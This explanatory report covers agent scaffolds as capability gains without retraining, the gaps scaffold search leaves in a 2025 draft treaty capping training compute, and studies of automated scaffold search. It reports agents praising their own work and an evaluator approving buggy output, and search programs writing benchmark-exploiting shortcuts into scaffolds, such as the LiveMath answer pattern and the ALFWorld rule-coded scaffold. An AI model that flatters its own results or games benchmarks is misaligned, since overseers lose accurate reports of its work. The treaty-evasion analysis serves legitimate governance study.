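# Agent Scaffolds and Tool Integration as Capability Growth Without Training

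## What a scaffold is and how it adds capability to a fixed model

An agent scaffold is the software around an AI model. It controls what text the model receives, which tools the model's output can trigger, what the system stores for later, and how multiple calls to the model are combined. Many papers call this a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model, from the standing instructions that precede a user's request to the trimming of conversations that grow too long. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex consist of a model and a scaffold, and their makers can rewrite the scaffold without changing the model.

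The model at the centre of a scaffold is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input into output. A training run changes the weights. Developers adjust them until the model predicts huge amounts of text well, then usually train it further on examples of useful behaviour. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Inference means running the finished model, which doesn't change the weights. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and produce output one token at a time.

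Because the weights stay fixed, a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If an agent seems to remember what it did ten minutes ago, the scaffold has put a record of it back into the input.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A user might ask such an agent to fix a function that returns wrong dates in leap years.

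1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, some facts about the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model and runs inference. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold executes it. The model only produces text, so this is the step at which anything happens on the computer.
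4. The scaffold appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again. The input now includes, say, an error message that was not there before.
5. The cycle repeats until the output is an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The scaffold treats that as the end and hands control back to the user.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) that one model call can handle. Codex uses compaction to stay within this limit. Once the conversation passes a threshold, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

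### What each addition contributes

In the leap-year repair, a model with no tools reads the function in the prompt and writes a corrected version without running it. A tool that executes commands lets the agent run the function on 29 February and read the result. A memory file helps once the job outgrows the context window. If the faulty function appears in sixty places, a new call can continue from notes on which places are finished and which fixes failed. A checker, here a set of automatic tests, keeps the loop going after a wrong answer. A second copy of the model, with identical weights and a prompt to find faults, might notice that the tests don't cover 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year.

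Real systems combine these parts. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models image-analysis tools, web search and a memory for intermediate results, and tested them on 22 visual benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.3 without tools and 70.2 with them. In one counting problem, the system queried an object detector twice and kept both sets of outlines in memory. A fresh session of the same model then wrote a program that reconciled the two sets and corrected an undercount. More reasoning alone helped much less. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna without tools, going from the second-highest reasoning setting to the highest multiplied token use by 2.7 and added 0.7 points.

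An engineering post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares a single agent with a scaffold that runs several copies of the same model. An engineer used each setup to have Claude Opus 4.5 build a program for making retro video games. In the scaffold, one copy planned, one built, and one clicked through the running program and reported bugs. The single agent's program looked fine, but the game did not respond to input. The scaffold cost more than twenty times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play. Because this is one comparison by the scaffold's own designer, it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measurement of its effect. According to the post, the builder should not grade itself because agents tend to praise their own work. Even the separate evaluator at first approved work after finding real bugs in it, and the engineer had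 to revise its prompt several times to make it strict.

How much a scaffold adds depends on what it is compared with. Unlike *OpenVLHarness*, which compares tools with no tools, Liu and Han compare competent products with each other. They ran seven models in three production scaffolds on the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Swapping one scaffold for another changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Larger differences between products have been published. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a range of 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but Liu and Han object that nearly all such figures come from single runs, when scores from ten repeats of one unchanged setup can differ by up to 6 points.

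Some scaffolds also help one model and harm another. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ReAct, a simple fixed loop of reasoning, action and observation, on simulated science experiments. ReAct raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 36.2 to 54.8 but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's from 23.1 to 11.0.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The simplest thing a scaffold can do is try again. Let p be the probability that one complete attempt at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

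pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With p = 0.001, the chance is about 2% for twenty attempts and about 63% for a thousand. If p = 0, the chance stays at zero no matter how many attempts the scaffold makes.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines pass@k for a whole benchmark as the average of this quantity over the tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Two systems with equal pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. On a benchmark of two tasks, for example, one system might always solve the first task and never the second, while another solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at twenty attempts per task the first system is still at 50% and the second is at almost 100%.

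Researchers do not know p, so they run n attempts on a task, count c successes, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. The estimate is unbiased only if the attempts are independent and come from an unchanging system. A scaffold that carries notes from a failed attempt into the next one violates that condition, because p then changes between attempts.

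High pass@k, also called coverage, means that the attempts usually include a correct answer, but someone or something still has to find it. If the twenty attempts above each have a 10% chance of being correct, a scaffold that picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time, while one with a perfect checker succeeds 88% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss, the generation-verification gap, as pass@k minus the rate at which the system submits a correct answer.

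Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, entirely closes the gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it, but only for problems that people can state in its language. Most tasks have no comparable checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an experiment in which coverage climbed past 95% as samples accumulated, while majority voting and trained scoring models stopped improving at around 100 samples. Better checkers can close part of this gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many imperfect ones and brought Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, to an average of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had gone through extensive further training. Repeated sampling therefore helps most where checking is easy and reliable, and much less where the only check is a human expert or a physical experiment.

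### Elicitation and expansion

A scaffold can raise a benchmark score by making success more frequent on tasks the system could already sometimes solve, or by bringing new tasks within reach. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. They hold the model fixed, vary only the scaffold, and compare pass@k curves. Elicitation raises the curve at k = 1 but leaves it about the same at large k, whereas expansion also raises it at large k.

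One of their cases shows how expansion can happen with no change in the weights. A question required the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold ran two searches, and its second search merely restated the question. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the page on George Litto, the producer, and the system ended by answering that the texts did not mention one. A revised scaffold used the second search to look up what the first had turned up. It reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. The model could read the page perfectly well all along, but the old scaffold never put it in front of the model. (Programs that search for better scaffolds produced this revision, and most of their measured gains look more like elicitation.)

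The line between the two depends on the number of attempts. A task that a model completes on average once in 200 tries will show no success in 128 tries slightly more than half the time, so a task can only be called out of reach for a given number of attempts. The *Blow Out* case is more convincing than its zero successes alone would be, because the mechanism is visible. Elicitation can also be harmful. Raising the chance of success per attempt from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the expected number of tries from a thousand to ten, even though it brings no new task within reach of someone with unlimited attempts.

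### Gains that do not come from the model

In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements non-model gains and divide them by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, through longer reasoning or more attempts. For example, they cite a method that let a model with 4 billion parameters (weights) perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. It also includes fine-tuning, a short extra training run for a narrow use, so some non-model gains do involve training. Asset gain comes from joining a model to something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

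They worry about safety tests before release, because a developer can test only the combinations it thinks of, and a scaffold spreads freely at almost no cost once someone has published how to build it. They also consider the objection that the base model may still set the limit, since the most impressive scaffolded systems run on models at or near the frontier. They reply that as the accessible level of capability rises, more people gain access to dangerous capabilities, even if the ceiling stays where it was. That is a fair point about who can do harm, but it leaves open whether a scaffold can lift a weaker model over a given ceiling.

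The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds add more or less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the scaffold OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineer likewise removed parts of the three-role scaffold when a newer model made them unnecessary. Goemans and colleagues accept that basic additions help less as models improve, but they think complex systems with many agents and tools can gain more from a stronger model.

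### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to put all such gains on one scale. If a model trained with compute C is given an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated training compute of C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter model that generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and used a trained verifier to choose among them beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

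Most of the techniques in their survey scored above 5 and many above 20, but the spread was enormous:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 times |
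| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Toolformer, a model taught to use a calculator, search and other tools | from no gain to over 20 | about 0.1% of the original run | unchanged |
| InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% | unchanged |

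The largest figure in the table comes from a technique that changes the model's weights. For techniques that leave the weights fixed, the table shows factors of roughly ten to thirty on favourable benchmarks, measured in 2023. Goemans and colleagues note that standard prompting and tool use have since become ubiquitous, so these factors shouldn't be applied to current models.

Davidson and colleagues discuss the measure's weaknesses. They ran no experiments and worked from published results, whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Many of the models they compared were not trained in the most efficient way, which distorts the ratio. A huge gain can mean only that extra training compute does little for that test. People also build agents for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, because they require running code or operating laboratory equipment, and for those tasks C′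 does not exist and the ratio has no meaning.

### The question for rules on training

In AI governance, a red line is a capability that a rule or agreement prohibits any AI system from reaching. An input-based prohibition instead limits what goes into making AI, such as training compute or chips. A cap on training compute, such as the one a 2025 draft treaty proposes, is an input-based prohibition meant to keep systems short of red lines. Such a cap is attractive because it seems practical to enforce. Training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that few organisations can afford it, and inspectors might be able to find those that do it. Davidson and colleagues point out that inspectors would miss cheap enhancements added after training.

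Compute-equivalent gain is an imperfect measure, but it shows why scaffolds matter for limits on training. Suppose a rule caps training compute at C and a scaffold has a gain of 10 on some dangerous task. With that scaffold, a model trained at the cap, which people may legally have and run, performs on that task like a model trained with ten times the legal limit. Regulators could set the cap lower to allow for this if they knew an upper bound on the gain. A limit on training alone leaves open how much people can improve a permitted model afterward.

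## The 2025 draft agreement to limit AI training, and what it leaves lawful

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI model. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote the paper. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. They define ASI as AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

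### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by size. The last column shows roughly how long each would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only | A week to two years |
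| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over two years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over ten weeks |

Under Article V, any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered facility. Governments register these facilities with the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty day to day. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for inference, while inspectors check for prohibited training.

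Article VIII restricts research because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models under a fixed compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to require monitoring. Limits on chips alone would not stop algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers could have produced half of them with only 8 H100s.

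### Why the draft limits compute and not capabilities

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits training compute instead because a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, at least while algorithms and data stay the same.

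MIRI also lists the weaknesses of this proxy. Researchers understand the effect of compute in pre-training fairly well, but they are much less sure how compute spent in later training or at inference affects performance (MIRI cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues). Nobody knows how much training would produce ASI. The 10^24 limit is a gamble that this much compute is not enough to produce it with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

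The cap covers only new training. People could keep using every model that existed before the agreement, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025, and they note that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. A scaffold builder could therefore start from the best model they had access to on the day the agreement took effect, rather than from one trained at the cap.

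### A laboratory that trains nothing

A hypothetical laboratory downloads gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The laboratory never changes the weights. It uses 10^25 FLOP of inference to search for a better scaffold. A program writes variants of the prompts, tools and memory rules, runs each variant on many tasks, and keeps those that score best.

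That is ten times the largest training run the treaty permits. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per active parameter per token. By that rule, the budget is enough for about 10^15 tokens, or a billion agent runs of a million tokens each. Long prompts would reduce the number somewhat.

**Article IV, on training, does not apply.** Article II defines a training run as a computation that optimises an AI's parameters, such as weights and biases. The definition covers any search method, so an evolutionary search over weights would count as training, but one over prompts would not. None of the laboratory's 10^25 FLOP counts towards any threshold. If the laboratory later fine-tuned the model on records of its best runs, that would be training, though a training run under 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

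**Articles V and VII, on chips, would open the laboratory to inspection but would not stop it.** The search would take about 20 years on 16 H100s and about four months on 1,000, even at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for training, so the laboratory would need a registered facility. The operator of such a facility declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors can measure power use and network traffic or rerun part of the declared work. They can also limit the bandwidth between chips, because training with current methods needs far more of it than inference does. These checks are mainly meant to distinguish training from inference, and the laboratory is doing only inference. A smaller search could avoid registration by using 16 H100s, which can supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, enough for roughly 50 trillion tokens from this model.

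Article XIII lets the technical body require tests only of models that came out of declared training under the treaty. The laboratory's model is older than the treaty and has had no further training, so the article doesn't oblige the laboratory to submit its improved system. This is a gap, because Scher and colleagues want the body to keep track of elicitation. They write in their notes that new prompting methods might make an old AI perform much better on some critical test.

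Article I, which covers superintelligence (ASI), does apply. It bans developing ASI "by any means", and the draft defines AI as a computational system, which is broad enough to include a model together with its scaffold. If the search produced ASI, the laboratory would be in breach no matter how little training it had done. The rule is less clear for a search that has not produced ASI. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", and the last part of that phrase refers to the other articles. The draft presumes that unauthorised development in breach of the training limits is aimed at ASI, but the laboratory has not exceeded those limits, so another country would have to argue its case without that presumption.

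### Is scaffold search restricted research?

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. It lists four kinds: better methods for training general-purpose AI, decentralised training, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Scaffolds are not on the list. The article also permits and encourages research on specific applications, so a scaffold built for drug discovery appears lawful.

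Definition 19 gives the laboratory some further support, but it does not create an exemption. It defines "methods used to create frontier models" and excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. However, none of the fifteen articles uses that phrase outside the definition, and Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". The exclusion is still some evidence of what the drafters intended.

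The opposite reading also has support. The list in Article VIII begins with the word "includes", so it need not be complete. In the notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might increase the capabilities of AIs, and they include advances in the algorithms used in "pre-training, post-training, and inference". A better scaffold could easily fit that description. But an inference algorithm could mean something narrower, such as a faster way to generate tokens. The notes are also commentary, which can help resolve an ambiguity in a treaty but cannot add a rule to it.

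On balance, the permissive reading is stronger when the search begins. The AI methods that the draft names as restricted are all training methods, and the authors write that their framework "focuses on preventing training". The restrictive reading becomes more plausible if the search starts to produce large gains across many kinds of tasks, because it would then be hard to deny that the work advances toward ASI. Whether scaffold research is lawful would therefore depend on capabilities that nobody can know in advance. This is awkward for the draft, because the authors chose to limit compute on the grounds that a model's capabilities can't be predicted.

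The technical body could settle the matter after the fact. Its Research Controls division can revise the categories of restricted research, and its director can change the boundary immediately for up to thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk. But a dispute could be dangerous before then, because Article XII allows countries to seize or destroy AI hardware, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone is working toward ASI in violation of the treaty. If China considers a scaffold search lawful and the United States considers it a step toward ASI, both can find support in the current text.

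Redrafting could remove the ambiguity by either permitting or restricting this research. One added sentence in Article VIII could exempt research that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, which would make the laboratory's work lawful until its system became ASI. Alternatively, the article could add a fifth category of restricted research, covering software that substantially raises a model's general capabilities without training. That version would need a measurable trigger, such as the inference compute spent on the search or the gain on an agreed set of tests. Article XIII would also have to cover old models in new scaffolds. The exemption is far easier to enforce, but it would give up control over capability gains whose size nobody can bound in advance.

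### If a permitted model is already dangerous

Scher and colleagues concede that their approach works only if the world stops before anyone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. After that, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, and controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They say the same of any AI that can substantially automate AI development. They argue that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. AI companies already scan their users' requests for signs of biological weapons development, but Scher and colleagues do not know how comprehensive that scanning is or whether it would stay reliable with more capable models.

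The draft relies on an August 2025 judgement that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI much through inference. That judgement quickly became outdated. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The draft would permit every model from the intervening period.

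Scaffolds make the concession broader than it first appears. A model that is harmless on its own might be dangerous inside a scaffold that someone writes two years after the treaty takes effect, and the condition for controlling inference would then be met without any new training. Some evidence suggests the cap would still limit what inference can achieve. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that top scores still require more training as well as more inference, although that analysis leaves out repeated sampling.

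### Verifying a ban on scaffold research

Suppose the parties chose the stricter redraft. Article IX provides the means of enforcing research restrictions. Each country sets up an agency that keeps in contact with researchers near the restricted areas and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials may interview those researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. (For the idea of restricting research at all, the notes cite several precedents, including United States export controls on encryption.)

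These measures are plausible for frontier training because few people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Many more people can build scaffolds, since a basic agent loop takes a few hundred lines of ordinary code. The draft's notes put the number of professional software developers at 47 million, which is an upper limit on who might need watching because most of them will never work on agents. If one official can conduct 200 interviews a year, interviewing 5,000 researchers annually would take 25 officials, while interviewing 47 million developers would take 235,000.

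Monitoring employment runs into the same problem, because a job writing software is not informative in the way that a job at a company training frontier models is. Embedded auditors would do better, because the makers of leading scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code are also leading AI developers and would probably have auditors anyway. Those auditors could catch a large internal search for better scaffolds, but they would not see a ten-person company doing similar work on a small cluster or a student publishing a useful design.

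The draft has another safeguard against secret research, but it would not catch work on scaffolds. Scher notes that ideas for better training often succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. A large training run on registered chips would expose an unapproved technique to inspectors. Researchers can test a new scaffold directly on the model they intend to use, without a large training run that inspectors would detect.

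Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions but leaves open which research they should cover. Several of these methods would miss the hypothetical laboratory. Inspectors who review training code would find no training. A rule that chips may run only approved models would not help if the model is approved. Third-party tests for unexplained capability gains would find nothing unless the testers also had the scaffold.

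Two of the automated methods look more promising. One is AI-assisted review of the code at high-risk organisations, and the other is running classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. A large search might stand out because it would repeat the same tasks under slightly different instructions, but a company testing an ordinary product would produce similar traffic. Scher also warns that users might disguise their work and that, because inference needs so few chips, classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered nearly every relevant cluster.

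Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level through criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment, but calls the figure speculative. The effect on scaffold work would probably be smaller, because businesses would still have strong reasons to improve the software around the models they may lawfully use, and work so close to ordinary programming would be hard to stigmatize.

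### How much of the capability stack a moratorium freezes

One writer on data-centre moratoriums makes this point more generally by dividing AI capability into six layers. The lower three are pre-training, later training, and the amount of compute a model uses when it runs. The upper three are the scaffold, the instructions and documents the model receives, and the surrounding digital environment, such as databases and services designed for agents. A moratorium on data centres constrains the lower three but has little effect on the upper three, because improvements there consist mostly of text files, simple code and ideas. Testing these improvements takes some inference, but far less compute than training a frontier model.

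The MIRI draft differs from such a moratorium in two ways. It restricts research, so its technical body could at least try to regulate the upper layers. But it does not limit inference, and it lets the stock of AI chips grow modestly for approved uses. Unless the parties extended the research restrictions to scaffolds, the draft would firmly limit only the two layers that involve training.

The writer who proposed the six layers has doubts about how much this matters. The biggest gains from prompts and scaffolds may come first, in which case the remaining improvement in a fixed model might be twofold or threefold rather than tenfold. This is a guess about effective capability, so it isn't comparable with the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated. Scarce inference would also slow the trial and error that good scaffolds require, though less so under the MIRI draft,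 because existing chips could keep running.

The last doubt is that some scaffolds, especially those that coordinate many agents, may not work well until models become more capable. The writer had limited success with such systems. If that doubt is right, halting training would also indirectly hold back the upper layers. The effect would depend on when the halt began, because each year of delay would add more capable models that people could lawfully keep using.

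## Programs that rewrite the scaffold around a fixed model

The hypothetical laboratory's search for a better scaffold is a real technique, though published searches are much smaller. Engineers have usually improved scaffolds by hand. They read the record of a failed run, guess what went wrong, change a prompt or a tool, and run the agent again. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a coding agent. They think this approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents improved a great deal.

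They state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let M be a model with fixed weights, H a scaffold, and x a task drawn from some distribution X. Running M inside H on x produces a trajectory τ, the full record of the agent's work, and a scoring function r turns that record into a number. The search looks for the scaffold with the highest expected score:

H* = argmax over H of E[r(τ, x)], where x ~ X and τ ~ p_M(H, x).

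Training solves a similar problem by changing the model M, but here only the scaffold H varies. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the search uses the average score on a sample of tasks, called the search set. A scaffold can do well on the search set for reasons that don't carry over to other tasks, and much of the dispute about these methods is over how often this happens.

### The search loop in Meta-Harness

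1. The program starts with a few scaffolds that people wrote and runs the model inside each one on the search set.
2. For every scaffold, it saves the source code, the scores and the trajectories in a folder.
3. A coding agent, the proposer, looks through the folder for failures and works out what probably caused them. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which read a median of 82 files per round in their most demanding setting.
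4. The proposer writes new scaffolds. Each is a single Python file that can change the prompts, the memory, the way the system looks things up and the order of model calls.
5. The program discards any scaffold that fails a basic check, tests the rest on the search set, and adds the results to the folder. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.
6. After a set number of rounds, the program returns the best scaffolds. Where possible, the researchers then test them on tasks that the proposer has never seen.

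A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Testing one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, so a whole run might produce 600 million. The hypothetical laboratory could use 10^15 tokens, over a million times as many, and small searches may be a poor guide to what a search that large would find.

The proposer needs the full trajectories. In a text classification experiment, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the proposer could read them, but 34.6% when it had only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs barely helped (34.9%), probably because they left out the details that explain a failure.

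The best classification scaffold found by the search scored 48.6% on unseen examples, compared with 40.9% for the best handwritten one, and used less than a quarter as much added context. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of those models were not used in the search. An ordinary keyword lookup reached 37.5%, so the search added only 1.3 percentage points beyond that.

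Lee and colleagues also beat a strong hand-built scaffold on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, scoring 76.4% against its 74.7% with Opus 4.6. This result is weaker evidence because they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They say this is standard practice on that benchmark, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that check would miss a rule that just happens to suit those tasks.

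### A model that edits its own scaffold

In Meta-Harness, the proposer can be far stronger than the model inside the scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, removed that help by having the same fixed model do the tasks and rewrite its own scaffold. (The weights never change, unlike in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), where training and scaffold edits go together.)

Their program first groups failures that have the same cause. Two runs might both time out, one because of a slow download and the other because the agent kept repeating a command, and these need different repairs. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The program tests every edit on two sets of tasks: a held-in set, whose failures the model has studied, and a held-out set, which it has not seen. If Δin and Δho are the changes in the number of passes on each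 set, the program accepts an edit only when

Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above zero.

The accepted edits are mundane. MiniMax M2.5 often ended a run without writing the file the task required, so one edit adds an instruction to create a first version as early as possible. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repeatedly failed to edit a script, then deleted it and stopped. Its new scaffold adds a reminder after a tool error that the missing file must exist at the end.

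Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved. The largest gain was on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and office apps, where GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. The smallest was GLM-5's rise from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

Part of these gains may come from rediscovering what commercial products already do, because the starting scaffold was deliberately minimal. The held-out tasks are also a weaker test than their name suggests, because the program rejects any edit that lowers the held-out score. That score would tend to rise even if the edits had no lasting value. On SWE-bench, GLM-5's held-out score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts. The gain of more than 30 points on AppWorld's held-out tasks is much too large to be explained by this selection effect.

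### Search compared with trying again

Searching for a scaffold means running the model many times, and repeated attempts alone raise the success rate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts, giving each five rounds per task. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

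| Method | Tasks solved, no tests available | Tasks solved at least once, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold search across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests to show which attempts had worked, scaffold search did slightly worse than a single attempt. It lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. When tests were available, scaffold search helped, but simply retrying helped more.

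A finished scaffold could still be the better choice, because people can reuse it on new tasks without another search. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a scaffold with 10 more, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search. They suggest that a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most of these tasks, so a better scaffold can add little.

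They then tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games in which the player has to discover the rules. Scores reflect how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with a human. Within the same limit of 2,000 actions, letting the agent rewrite its scaffold during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents wrote new tools, such as one that compares successive frames.

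Unlike the command-line tasks, the games are unfamiliar to the model and give detailed feedback after each step. Scaffold search probably works best under those conditions. But each scaffold in this experiment was used for only one game, so the scores do not show that any of them would help with another game.

### Where the gains come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a scaffold's gain on the search set into three parts. They measure four scores:

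- S₀, the original scaffold
- S₀⁺, the original scaffold with as much inference as the new one uses
- S₁, the new scaffold
- S₁⁻, the new scaffold with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled

The three parts are then

- extra inference: T = S₀⁺ − S₀
- overfitting: O = S₁ − S₁⁻
- the remainder: G = S₁⁻ − S₀⁺

and they add up to the whole gain, S₁ − S₀. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings. Some shortcuts will escape notice, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on improvement that would carry over to other tasks.

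Qwen3-4B, a small model, gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified with a new scaffold. The scaffold warned against any patch that added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful repairs in the search set tended to be short. This rule overfits to the search set, and it accounted for 23% of the gain. The scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls, which accounted for another 23%. The remaining 54% came from changes that would help with almost any repair, such as telling the model when its edit had not altered any file.

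Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search program, and 21 showed statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra inference 14%, leaving at most 32% for real improvement.

The average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Overfitting averaged 85% across the 13 of 21 combinations that used LiveMath or ALFWorld, both of which contain easily exploited patterns. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that another answer was true but that mathematicians could prove something stronger. That option was always correct. All three search programs detected this pattern and wrote it into their scaffolds. The test questions had the same pattern. One scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions that included such an option,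 but only 22 of the other 71.

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as heating a potato and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, built a scaffold for a tiny model with 0.8 billion parameters. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the search set without calling the model. The code listed where each object was likely to be, matched the wording of each task to a fixed recipe, and chose every action by rule. It also solved 93.3% of the held-out tasks, because they use the same simulated world and rules.

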